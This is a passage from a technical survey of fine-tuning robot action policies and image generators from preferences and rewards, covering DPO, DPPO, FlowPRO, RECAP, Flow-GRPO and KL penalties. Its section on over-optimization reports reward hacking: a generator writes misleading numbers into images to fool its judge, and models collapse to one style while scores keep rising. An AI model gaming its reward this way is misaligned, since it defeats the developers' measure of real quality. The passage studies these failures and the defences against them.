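The starting value corresponds to DPO's normalizing constant. It cancels when two answers share a prompt, and the end value is zero once an answer is complete. For robot clips, neither term necessarily cancels. In the gripper example, ignoring the KL penalty, the two value terms add up to +2 for A and −9 for B. DPO would leave out this difference of 11, which is larger than the reward gap of 6 between the clips. If a labeller preferred A for its higher reward, DPO would train the gripper to move away from the target.

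The remaining term, which contains the log-ratios, is the negative of regret. DPO's loss therefore still makes sense for clips with different starting points if people judge by regret, and Hejna and colleagues include a version of CPL with this loss. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) addresses a similar problem with length. In its formulation, a constant appears at every step and does not cancel if one trajectory has more steps than the other, so the method reweights the steps.

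Chance creates a different difficulty. For a complete trajectory $\tau$, DPO's ideal distribution also includes the environment's responses:

$$p^*(\tau)\propto\Big[\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

A policy chooses actions but cannot change the transition probabilities $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. Suppose a robot can carry a cup slowly for a guaranteed reward of 2, or quickly for a 20% chance of 5 and otherwise nothing, which averages 1. If the reference model chooses each move half the time and $\beta=1$, the ideal distribution over trajectories contains quick moves 80% of the time, and 97% of those succeed. No policy can achieve this, because the environment fixes the success rate of quick moves at 20%. A policy that chose the quick move 80% of the time would earn about 1.2 on average, less than the reference model's 1.5. The best policy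 under the same KL penalty chooses the slow move 73% of the time.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that this kind of reweighting favours risky actions because one very good outcome can dominate many bad ones. He remedies this by changing the policy while keeping the environment's probabilities fixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise treats this optimism as an artifact of the mathematics. Real robots face random outcomes, for instance from motor noise, as *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) points out.

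DPO's loss is still computable, because the environment's probabilities are the same for the policy and the reference model and cancel in their ratio. But if people judge by outcomes, the loss depends on how often each move wins, not on its average reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the quick move would win about 29% of comparisons with the slow one, which happens to lead to nearly the right policy. If success were worth 50 instead of 5, the quick move's average reward would be 10, but it would win only 30% of comparisons, so DPO would still favour the slow move.

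### Trials, resets and invisible forces

Christiano and colleagues used simulated robots, so they could assume that practice was much easier to obtain than human feedback. Their 700 comparisons covered about 35 minutes of movement, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policies did. At that rate, a real robot would need more than 58 hours of movement for one task, and someone would have to pick it up whenever it fell. Comparing clips from the same starting state would also require resetting the scene each time.

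Early practice could also damage a real arm or injure someone nearby. The first clips in their experiments came from an untrained policy that moved at random. CPL avoids new trials by learning from recordings, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on it to learn safer policies. But recordings, like the stored pairs in Diffusion-DPO, cannot show faults that training introduces.

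A video also leaves out relevant information. The standard rewards for the simulated robots penalized large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because labellers could not see the torques. A person may therefore prefer a smooth movement without noticing that it strains the motors or presses too hard on an object.

### Can a model do the judging?

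Watching robot videos takes time, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take in images and text, to judge them. *ROOT* (2026) searches for rewards that make simulated robots move in a requested style, such as a crab-like crawl. Three models rate each robot's posture and coordination from 1 to 5, using videos from three angles and facts from the simulator. *ROOT* checks these ratings against measurements of the robot's state, because a movement can look plausible even if the wrong feet touch the ground.

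In *ROOT*, people also compare videos without knowing which method produced them. The preference score leaves out ties, which can make a lead look larger than it is. For example, 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties would give a score of 75%, although people preferred the method in only 30 of 100 comparisons.

*R2S-Eval* (2026) gives both policies the same task and starting configuration, so neither benefits from an easier start. A model describes each video before choosing one, and the videos appear in random order. A single pair can still differ by luck, so the method averages over many pairs.

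A judge also needs to see enough of the movement, because a final frame may show a cup in the right place but not that the robot knocked over a glass on the way. *Robometer* (2026) compares a judge trained on whole videos with one that sees only the final frame, using 500 pairs from each dataset.

Model judges sometimes disagree. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026), a study of models that predict robot videos, tried three judges and kept the two that agreed most. Their agreement was only moderate on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two judges agree 75% of the time and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.5. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since both judges may miss the same mistake.

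Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings is a better test if the sample is large enough. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) compares its own trained judge with eight others on 50 videos that people had rated. With so few videos, a measured correlation of 0.6 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.75, so the test can't reliably separate judges of similar quality. *RoboAlign-R1* calls the test a cross-check, not a replacement for human evaluation. *RoboJudge* (2026) measures the size of the errors as well as correlation with human ratings, which matters because a judge that always scores one point too high can have a perfect correlation. Even perfect agreement with people who watched the same videos would not show how hard the robot was pressing.

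## How are diffusion and flow robot policies fine-tuned from feedback?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, turn each command into tokens and predict them as a language model predicts words. Others, including Physical Intelligence's $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, attach a flow-matching network to a vision-language model. This network, called the action expert, turns noise into an action chunk, a short run of future commands. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-armed robot using chunks of 50 commands with 20 numbers each, enough for one second of movement. The action expert produced all 1,000 numbers together in ten denoising steps.

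This design produces smooth, rapid movement and handles tasks that people do in more than one way. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that outputs the average movement will hit the cup. A denoising model can generate a path on either side, depending on its starting noise.

Training these robot policies raises the same problems as training image generators. The probability of a finished chunk of actions is impractical to compute, and a flow model's steps are deterministic. The robot also has to act on each chunk and observe the result before it denoises the next one, so every step in the world includes a whole chain of denoising steps.

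### One decision process inside another

*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard et al., 2024) combines the policy's denoising steps and the robot's actions into one long decision process. Its method, DPPO, extends DDPO from image generation to robot control.

| | Earlier denoising steps | Last denoising step |
|---|---|---|
| State | Observation and noisy chunk | Observation and nearly clean chunk |
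| Decision | A slightly cleaner chunk | The finished chunk |
| What follows | The observation stays the same | The robot moves, the world responds, and a new chunk starts as noise |
| Reward | 0 | Whatever the task gives |

As in DDPO, each decision is a Gaussian draw, so PPO can train the policy.

The chain of denoising decisions gets long even for a short task. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks such as picking up butter and putting it in a tray. *πRL* (Chen, Liu et al., 2025) allowed 240 commands per attempt in LIBERO's "Spatial" tasks. The robot executed five commands from each chunk before observing the scene again, and $\pi_0$ used four denoising steps per chunk. An attempt that used all 240 commands therefore contained 48 chunks and 192 denoising decisions, compared with 50 for each image in DDPO, and received a single reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

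DPPO simplifies the credit problem by judging chunks instead of denoising steps. With $k$ denoising steps still to come, the advantage is

$$\hat A=\gamma_d^{\,k}\,\big(R_t-V(s_t)\big)$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted reward from chunk $t$ onward and $V(s_t)$ is a value network's prediction from the robot's situation alone. The factor $\gamma_d$ is below 1, so noisier steps count for less. With $\gamma_d=0.9$, the four steps of a chunk get weights of 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1. *MoDex* (2026), which uses DPPO to train a robot hand to grasp several objects in turn, justifies this by saying that a very noisy chunk contains little information about the task. In image generation, by contrast, the early steps settle the layout and seem to gain most from better credit.

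Robot diffusion policies can have up to 100 denoising steps, but Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the last few was faster, used less memory and gave equally good final results. A frozen copy of the original network runs the earlier steps.

Ren and colleagues report that DPPO, a policy gradient method, was the strongest method overall for fine-tuning diffusion policies in simulated benchmarks. Earlier researchers had expected policy gradients to work badly for these policies because denoising makes the decision process much longer. The policies had already learned from demonstrations before fine-tuning, so the result is weaker evidence about training from scratch.

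### Making a flow policy random

DPPO needs a random sampler, which $\pi_0$ lacks. Chen and colleagues add the randomness in two ways. One of them, Flow-SDE, puts Flow-GRPO's noisy sampler inside DPPO's two-level process. It adds noise at only one randomly chosen step per chunk, which reduces the 192 random decisions in the example to 48. This made training about twice as fast.

Flow-Noise trains an extra network to set the noise level and discards it after training. The method treats each action chunk as one decision and uses the density of the whole denoising path, which is the product of the densities of its steps. If each of four steps becomes 1.05 times as likely, the path becomes 1.22 times as likely, just above PPO's usual clipping limit of 1.2.

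Both versions use PPO with a critic (a value network) and train only the 300-million-parameter action expert. The table shows success rates on four simulated benchmarks. ManiSkill has 4,352 combinations of objects, containers and tables, and MetaWorld has 50 tasks. The CALVIN figure is the share of 1,000 episodes in which the robot completed five tasks in a row.

| Benchmark | Model | Supervised | Flow-SDE | Flow-Noise |
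|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | $\pi_0$ | 57.6% | 96.1% | 97.6% |
| LIBERO | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 77.1% | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| ManiSkill | $\pi_0$ | 38.4% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| ManiSkill | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 40.1% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| MetaWorld | $\pi_0$ | 50.8% | 78.1% | 85.8% |
| MetaWorld | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 43.8% | 70.7% | 66.1% |
| CALVIN | $\pi_0$ | 57.5% | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| CALVIN | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 61.3% | 87.0% | 84.5% |

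The LIBERO gains look larger than they are because the starting models had been trained on very few demonstrations. For $\pi_{0.5}$, it was 40 of the 1,692 in the full dataset. Supervised training on the full dataset reached 94.2% with $\pi_0$ and 96.9% with $\pi_{0.5}$, only a few points below the reinforcement-learning results. The experiment mainly shows that simulated practice can replace most of the demonstrations. The figures are fairly precise, since the tests covered 500 starting positions in each of four groups of tasks.

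In the Spatial tasks, each training round ran 64 simulated robots eight times, with each robot carrying out 240 commands per run, for a total of 122,880 commands. At 20 commands a second, a single real robot would need 1.7 hours for one round and about five weeks for the planned 500 rounds.

The improvement carried over to new conditions but not to new tasks. In ManiSkill tests with changes to the scene's appearance, the objects or the starting positions, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate rose from 26.4% before Flow-SDE training to 49.3% after it. On five MetaWorld tasks that were not in the training set, the success rate fluctuated during training without a clear gain.

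GRPO is commonly used to fine-tune language and image models, but it did worse than PPO on LIBERO, where $\pi_0$ reached a 90.0% success rate with GRPO and 96.0% with PPO. This may be because PPO's critic allows the steps before a mistake, such as dropping an object, to get a different advantage from the mistake itself, while ordinary GRPO gives the whole attempt one advantage.

Chen and colleagues also found that a noise level that hurt performance at first was better for learning. On the Spatial tasks, $\pi_0$ began with 65.2% success without noise and 46.6% at a noise level of 0.8. After 100 training steps at that level, it succeeded 98.1% of the time without noise. Training at a level of 0.2 reached only 73.1%. They attribute the weaker result to the large gradients that come with low noise, which also cause problems for DDPO as $\sigma$ shrinks.

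Longer chunks involved a similar trade-off. A policy that executed 20 commands between observations started out better than one that executed ten (72.6% against 70.5%) but was worse after training (89.2% against 95.5%). With longer chunks, the robot observes its surroundings less often, and it is harder to tell which commands led to the reward.

### Replacing the ratio with a change in loss

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid step probabilities altogether. Their Flow Policy Optimization (FPO) shares its name with a slightly earlier method by McAllister and colleagues. It freezes $\pi_0$ and trains a separate flow model, whose output $x$ is a latent code that $\pi_0$ decodes into movement. After each update, the program recalculates the flow-matching loss $\ell$ on stored codes and compares it with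 the loss under the model that generated them:

$$\Delta=\ell_{\text{old}}(x)-\ell_\theta(x),\qquad \rho=\exp\Big(\beta\,\frac{\Delta-\mathrm{mean}(\Delta)}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta)}\Big)$$

The number $\rho$ replaces PPO's probability ratio. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the loss falls by 0.03 on one code, falls by 0.01 on a second and rises by 0.01 on a third. The values of $\rho$ are then 1.13, 1.00 and 0.88.

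This assumes that a code becomes more likely when its loss falls, which is plausible for small changes but not guaranteed. The standardization is a bigger concern. If all three changes were a hundred times smaller, the ratios would be the same, so the clip cannot distinguish a tiny update from a dangerous one. It also cannot detect that every code has become less likely. Lyu and colleagues also write that they stop gradients through $\rho$. Taken literally, this would leave their policy loss with no gradient, so the released description must be incomplete.

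On LIBERO, FPO averaged 87.2%, compared with 85.5% for $\pi_0$-FAST (which predicts actions as tokens), 81.0% for an autoregressive model trained with online reinforcement learning, and 76.5% for supervised OpenVLA. There is no figure for $\pi_0$ before FPO training, but Chen and colleagues list 94.2% for $\pi_0$ after ordinary supervised training on all the LIBERO demonstrations. The training data may differ, but FPO's lower score is hard to count as an advance.

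The evidence is better on ALOHA Transfer Cube, a simulated task for two arms, where the success rate rose from about 40% to 65%. The original policy often gripped the cube from the side and lost its grip, while the trained policy learned to grip from above. In an ablation on a single LIBERO task, the success rate was 78.5% with the full method, 45.1% without clipping, and 32.4% when soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, replaced the loss-based update. Clipping therefore helped on this task, regardless of what it limits. Lyu and colleagues do not report how many attempts these percentages are based on, and they ran all the tests in simulation.

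### Pairs from a robot that backs up

FlowPRO fine-tunes a policy from human corrections on a real robot, using neither a reward nor a simulator. An operator watches the robot and intervenes when it is about to fail. The robot then moves back to a position just before the mistake, and a headset shows the operator how the scene looked at that moment so they can put the objects back. The operator then steers the robot through the task correctly. The correction becomes the winner of a preference pair, and the robot's own attempt becomes the loser. Because both start from the same state, neither benefits from an easier starting point, a problem that makes many robot comparisons misleading.

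DPO needs two actions for the same state, but the two paths share only their first state. For a later state on the losing path, a program generates the winning action as a chunk of 50 commands. The first 35 follow a smooth curve to the correct path, and the other 15 follow that path. Nobody has tried these movements on the robot. Wu and colleagues argue that they are safe because each curve usually covers a centimetre or less, and the program does not start one near the end of a losing path, where collisions are most likely.

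For states on the correct path, the winner and loser are the same action, so the comparison contributes no gradient and only the rest of the loss affects training.

The loss begins with an implicit reward, which is positive if the policy models an action better than the reference model does:

$$r(a)=\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\text{ref}}(a)-\ell_\theta(a)\big)$$

Flow-DPO uses only the gap between the winner's reward $r^w$ and the loser's $r^l$. To hold each reward in place separately, FlowPRO adds a proximal term for each action:

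$$\mathcal L_{\text{PRO}}=-\log\sigma(r^w-r^l)-\frac12\sum_{r\in\{r^w,\,r^l\}}\big[\log\sigma(r)+\log\sigma(-r)\big]$$

A policy with rewards of +1 and −1 has the same gap of 2 as one with rewards of −4 and −6, so the first term is 0.13 for both. The proximal terms add 1.63 for the first policy and 5.02 for the second. The loss is lowest at rewards of about +0.76 and −0.76, so the policy has a finite target, as in DMPO and LAIR for images. The full objective multiplies this loss by one-third and adds ordinary supervised training on the winner.

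After one round of training, Wu and colleagues tested the parts on the task of inserting two cosmetics containers into a holder. "New positions" means the objects started in areas the demonstrations didn't cover.

| Loss | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-DPO | 13% | 5% |
| Flow-DPO and supervised term | 87% | 70% |
| Supervised term alone | 90% | 75% |
| Flow-DPO and proximal term | 88% | 81% |
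| All three | 94% | 91% |

With Flow-DPO alone, the winner's implicit reward fell to around −100. The same failure ruined images and videos, and on a robot it produces movements that resemble neither the winner nor the loser. Adding a supervised term, as Reg-DPO did for video, fixed this but did no better than supervised training alone. The losing examples helped only with the proximal term.

The main experiment covered four real tasks over three rounds. Besides the cosmetics task, the robot had to cap a pen in mid-air, plug a USB lamp into a power strip held by its other arm, and unzip a pencil case, put a pen inside and zip it shut. The operators collected 90 to 161 pairs per task, in addition to 298 to 773 demonstrations for the supervised model. The table gives the final success rates with $\pi_{0.5}$.

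| Method | Cosmetics | Pen cap | USB | Pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 86% | 86% | 82% | 85% |
| DAgger, recent corrections emphasized | 93% | 92% | 89% | 87% |
| Advantage conditioning | 92% | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Whole-trajectory preferences | 95% | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| FlowPRO | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% |

DAgger is a standard method that adds human corrections to the demonstrations and ignores the failures. Giving recent corrections more weight was alone enough to produce about half of FlowPRO's lead over DAgger. The paper plots the supervised model's starting success rate but doesn't give the number.

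The FlowPRO paper's main text describes 100 attempts for each of three training runs, but its statistical appendix counts 100 attempts per entry in total. If the total is 100, a gap of two or three points on one task could easily be chance. However, FlowPRO came first in all eight combinations of task and starting model, and its overall lead over each rival is statistically significant.

The method still needs a person to supervise the robot, decide when to back up, and restore the scene. Only about 56% of surveyed operators agreed that resetting was quick and easy. Some mistakes, such as a spilled drink, would be difficult to undo.

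### Preferences over whole trajectories

GRAPE (2024) applies DPO to complete robot attempts. For a VLA that predicts action tokens, the log-ratio of an attempt can be computed exactly by summing the log-ratios of its actions. If the robot performed 47 of 48 actions well and dropped the object on the last one, the loss pushes down the probability of all 48.

In the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, GRAPE averaged 79.2% on LIBERO, 2.7 points above supervised OpenVLA. Wu and colleagues adapted GRAPE's idea to flow models by adding up FlowPRO's implicit rewards over each trajectory. This version, the "whole-trajectory" row in the table, scored three to seven points below FlowPRO across the eight combinations. It used FlowPRO's proximal loss instead of GRAPE's DPO loss, so the experiment tests the value of finer comparisons more than GRAPE itself.

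### Telling the policy which actions were good

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence take a different approach in *π\*0.6*, using RECAP to train a successor to $\pi_{0.5}$. They avoid policy gradients because a flow model has no convenient likelihood, and they avoid reward-weighted regression because it largely ignores bad attempts.

RECAP first trains a value network to predict how long the robot still needs to finish the task, as a negative share of the maximum length. Suppose the maximum is 1,000 steps and the value is −0.50, so the robot should need 500 more. If it expects to need only 400 after the next 50 steps, those steps have an advantage of

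$$-0.05+(-0.40)-(-0.50)=+0.05$$

If an estimated 480 are still needed, the advantage is −0.03. A threshold converts the advantage into a label of "good" or "bad", and the policy learns to imitate every action with its label as an extra input. When the robot is deployed, the label is always set to "good".

The label can also work like classifier-free guidance. With $I$ for the "good" label, the improved policy is

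$$\hat\pi(a\mid o)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid I,o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose the robot normally chooses between two grips equally often, but chooses the first 80% of the time when the label is "good". With $\beta=1$, it chooses the first grip 80% of the time, and with $\beta=2$, this rises to 94%. *ExToken* (2026) points out that conditioning on the label lets RECAP learn from demonstrations and from the robot's own flawed attempts without a policy gradient.

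The training data combined demonstrations, the robot's own attempts labeled as successes or failures, and corrections by human operators. Amin and colleagues report that, for some of the hardest tasks, the robot completed more than twice as many in the same time and failed about half as often. It made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for use in a factory. These long runs are good evidence of endurance, but they are the developer's own demonstrations, not independent trials.

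The "advantage conditioning" row in FlowPRO's table is a reduced form of RECAP. Wu and colleagues omitted the value network and labelled corrections as good and failures as bad. FlowPRO's lead of two to seven points therefore shows that its loss worked better on the same pairs, but not that FlowPRO would beat the full RECAP system.

### From the simulator to the robot

FlowPRO and RECAP train policies on real hardware, so their results don't depend on transfer from simulation. Policies trained in simulation have to work with real cameras, friction and objects that differ from the simulated ones.

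Ren and colleagues transferred a DPPO policy for furniture assembly to a real robot arm without using any real-world training data. They report that it lost much less performance in the transfer than a baseline policy did. They attribute this to DPPO's exploration, which stays close to the demonstrated movements, and to the resulting policies' robustness to disturbances.

Chen and colleagues put more effort into visual realism for $\pi_{\text{RL}}$. They built a photorealistic simulation of a real Franka arm's workspace and matched the simulated camera positions to the real ones. They then trained a pick-and-place policy on 20 demonstrations, followed by 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. On the real arm, the policy failed after supervised training alone and succeeded 40% of the time after reinforcement learning. They don't report the number of attempts, so 40% could mean two successes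 out of five. They say they still train in simulation because reinforcement learning requires so much practice.

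## What happens when a generator over-optimizes its reward?

A simulated robot usually gets its reward for completing a task, so a higher score usually means a better policy. An image generator often gets its reward from a network that predicts what people like. The network predicts well for most ordinary images but not for some unusual ones, and training moves the generator toward whatever scores highest. The score and the real quality rise together at first, but later the score may keep rising while the quality falls. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimization.

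Random errors in the reward would only slow progress. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Then images that score 2 points above average have a true quality 1 point above average, on average. Quality falls when training finds a kind of image that the network consistently overrates.

A speech model over-optimized for word error rate can become monotone, which a listener can hear in one recording. An image generator can also settle on one composition and style for each prompt, which no single image reveals. A user who asks for four versions then gets four near-copies, each of which may look good. How much this matters depends on the task. A robot needs only one reliable way to pick up a cup. *TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a problem given to a language model may have a single answer, while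 an image prompt has many acceptable ones.

### Noise, false labels and identical animals

Black and colleagues describe two clear cases in an appendix to the DDPO paper. In one, they kept rewarding the model for large JPEG files, and its images eventually turned into noise.

In the other case, which used the LLaVA reward and prompts that specified a number of animals, the model learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". The writing misled LLaVA about the number of turtles, so the image earned a high reward.

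A milder case appeared in the run that outscored DPOK while using no KL penalty. Black and colleagues trained the model on ImageReward and also tracked its LAION aesthetic score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations, shortly after the 20,000 at which they had compared the two methods.

*PRDP* (2024) reports a longer DDPO run on the aesthetic reward. The LAION predictor receives only the image, so a model can ignore the prompt without lowering its reward. After 250 epochs with 45 animal names as prompts, DDPO without a KL penalty generated similar images for all of them. The paper's own method, which has a KL penalty built into its objective, still generated images that matched their prompts.

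### What the KL penalty measures

The usual defence is the KL penalty. Flow-GRPO and DPOK add it up over the denoising steps, which gives an upper bound on the divergence between finished images. The chain rule for KL divergence shows how far the sum can exceed that divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths})=\mathrm{KL}(\text{images})+\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)\Big]$$

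The last term, which is never negative, measures how differently the two models arrive at the same image.

A two-step process in one dimension shows how far path divergence can exceed output divergence. The reference model starts at 0 and adds noise with standard deviation 1 at each step. Policy A adds the same noise but shifts the mean by +0.5 at both steps. Policy B shifts it by +0.5 at the first step and −0.5 at the second. Each shift adds its square divided by twice the noise variance to the path divergence, here $0.25/2=0.125$, so both policies have a path divergence of 0.25 and receive the same penalty. A's outputs average 1 instead of 0, and their divergence from the reference outputs is also 0.25. B's two shifts cancel, so its outputs have the same distribution as the reference outputs and a divergence of 0.

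Even an exact KL penalty on finished images may fail to preserve variety. Suppose the reference model produces 100 compositions equally often and the policy always produces the same one. The KL divergence is $\log 100$, about 4.6. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty for this collapse lowers the objective by only 0.046. If that composition's reward is 0.1 higher than the others', the best policy under the penalty produces it more than 99% of the time.

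A larger coefficient would help, but the right size varies between models. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), SDXL produced high-quality images at a coefficient of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion v1.4 broke down at 10 and did best at 0.1. Each setting took a separate run of 32 H100 GPU hours.

### Flow-GRPO without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on each of their three rewards with and without the KL penalty. They then measured general quality on DrawBench prompts. DeQA, one of their automatic measures, detects distortions and damaged textures.

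| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on training task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On GenEval and text rendering, the penalty barely reduced task scores and prevented a large loss of image quality. These rewards measure only objects or letters, so the rest of the picture could deteriorate without lowering the reward.

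PickScore evaluates the whole image, and quality held up without the penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that PickScore overlaps with their quality measures, which is plausible for ImageReward because human preferences shaped both. But without the penalty, the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results. Adding the penalty kept the images varied.

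The evidence for this collapse is a set of example images. The difference is easy to see in them, but Liu and colleagues did not calculate a diversity score, so we can't tell from the experiment how much variety the penalty preserved. Their quality scores come from automatic measures rather than human raters.

### Is the penalty the same as stopping early?

A KL penalty slows training, so it might work only by keeping the model from getting far enough to go wrong. If so, developers could drop the penalty and stop training sooner. Black and colleagues cite a 2022 study of reward over-optimization by Gao, Schulman and Hilton as suggesting that the two methods may be equivalent in practice. Liu and colleagues disagree. In their learning curves, the penalized model eventually reaches about the same reward as the unpenalized one while keeping its image quality.

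Stopping training early and penalizing divergence from the reference model should, in theory, give different results. Suppose a model can change in two ways, $x$ and $y$, with a reward of $x+y$ and a divergence of $x^2+9y^2$. Plain gradient ascent increases both equally, so it reaches a reward of 1 at $x=y=0.5$, with a divergence of 2.5. A penalized model reaches the same reward at $x=0.9$ and $y=0.1$, with a divergence of only 0.9. Stopping early limits how far the model moves, while the penalty also changes the direction. The two methods would give the same result if $x$ and $y$ contributed equally to the divergence.

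The GenEval results support the same conclusion. Both models scored 0.95, but the DeQA score was 2.77 without the penalty and 4.01 with it. However, the unpenalized model learned faster and may have kept deteriorating after it reached that reward. A fair test would compare its checkpoints at 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 with penalized checkpoints at the same rewards. Liu and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their claim is probably right for GenEval, but they have not shown how much of the benefit early stopping could provide, and they have no measurements to test the claim for variety.

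### Applying the penalty selectively

The penalty also slows useful changes, so *GARDO* (2025) applies it only to images whose reward looks unreliable. It estimates this uncertainty with additional, ready-made reward models, which avoids training new networks. In its experiments, penalizing the roughly 10% of samples with the highest uncertainty was enough to prevent reward hacking. The method depends on the additional reward models making different mistakes from the one used for training.

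*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* instead multiplies the penalty by the image's reward, scaled from 0 to 1. An image with a reward of 0.2 gets one-fifth of the full penalty, so the model can change bad images more freely. Good images get nearly the full penalty, which discourages the model from exploiting faults in the reward to score slightly higher.

The penalty is anchored to the original model with classifier-free guidance, because that model is much weaker without guidance. The method also uses a second reference that follows the policy. When this reference moved too quickly in a text-rendering test, the images became plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the reward but no longer showed the scene. With slow updates, the model reached a text accuracy of 0.92 and kept the original model's ImageReward score of 0.87. FlowPRO's anchor for robot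 policies also limits drift, but it acts on the implicit rewards of individual actions.

### Repairing the clip

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) argues that over-optimization in Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO comes partly from a fault in PPO's clipping. The clipping should limit updates toward good images and away from bad ones about equally, but it does not if most probability ratios fall below 1.

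Let $d$ be the distance that an update moves a step's mean, measured in standard deviations of the sampler's noise. For a random draw $z$ from a standard normal distribution, the new-to-old probability ratio satisfies

$$\log\rho=d\,z-\frac{d^2}{2}$$

The second term lowers the typical ratio below 1. With $d=0.5$ and the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, 42% of draws fall below the range and 27% rise above it. The upper limit restrains updates toward good images, so these updates are clipped less often.

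A language model's log-ratios also average below zero, because their average is a negative KL divergence, though Wang and colleagues present this shift as a difference from language models. Li and colleagues note that the ratios themselves average exactly 1 in theory. A few large ratios balance many small ones, and a finite batch may miss the large ones. The variation between steps is more specific to denoising. The same movement of the mean gives a much larger $d$ at the late, low-noise steps, so a single clipping range clips too much at those steps and almost nothing at the early ones.

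GRPO-Guard corrects both problems by changing the log-ratio before clipping:

$$\log\hat\rho=s\,\Big(\log\rho+\frac{d^2}{2}\Big)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the step's noise. Adding $d^2/2$ removes the shift. In the example, this alone would put 33% of draws below the range and 36% above it. Multiplying by $s$ makes the spread similar at every step. The method also rebalances the gradients, because low-noise steps would otherwise dominate the update.

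Wang and colleagues tested GRPO-Guard on SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev with GenEval, text-rendering and PickScore rewards. They report that it learned about as fast as training without a KL penalty and greatly reduced over-optimization. In their main illustration, Flow-GRPO's training reward kept rising while a separate "gold" score, which stands for real quality, fell. With GRPO-Guard, the gold score stayed stable at a comparable training reward. The correction makes the clip work as intended but does not make a faulty reward more accurate, so a long enough run could still exploit the reward's flaws.

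### Real images as an anchor

Data-regularized reinforcement learning uses real examples to limit drift. Alongside the reward, the model keeps training on real images with the ordinary denoising loss:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x_0,c)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim\text{data}}\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2\big]$$

The denoising loss comes from a bound on the log-likelihood of the data, so reducing it approximately reduces $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_\theta)$. This is the forward KL divergence, while the usual penalty uses the reverse.

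The direction of the divergence affects how strongly it penalizes lost variety. If the training data contains the same 100 equally likely compositions, and the policy gives 99 of them a probability of one in a million each, the forward divergence is 9.1. It rises to 13.6 at one in a hundred million and keeps growing as the probabilities approach zero, while the reverse divergence never exceeds about 4.6. Real images also include compositions that the policy has stopped producing, whereas the usual penalty acts only on the policy's own samples.

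Reg-DPO's supervised loss on real videos and Voxtral's continued training on real speech anchor DPO in a similar way. How well such an anchor works depends on the quality of the data. If the dataset contains many dull or badly composed images, the denoising loss pulls the model toward them even when the reward correctly scores them low.

### Matching the rewards instead of maximizing them

TMPO (trajectory matching policy optimization) changes the goal of training. Instead of making the highest-scoring images as likely as possible, it tries to give each image a share of the probability that depends on its reward. For a group of $K$ denoising paths with rewards $R_i$, the target shares and the advantages are

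$$q_i=\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}},\qquad A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the policy's probability density for path $i$ divided by the group's total density, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. Because both sets of shares add up to 1 within the group, the method needs no normalizing constant over all possible images.

The table shows three invented images with $\beta=2$. The policy already strongly favours the first.

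| Image | Reward | Policy's share | Target share | GRPO advantage | TMPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.51 | +0.82 | −0.56 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.42 | +0.59 | +2.13 |
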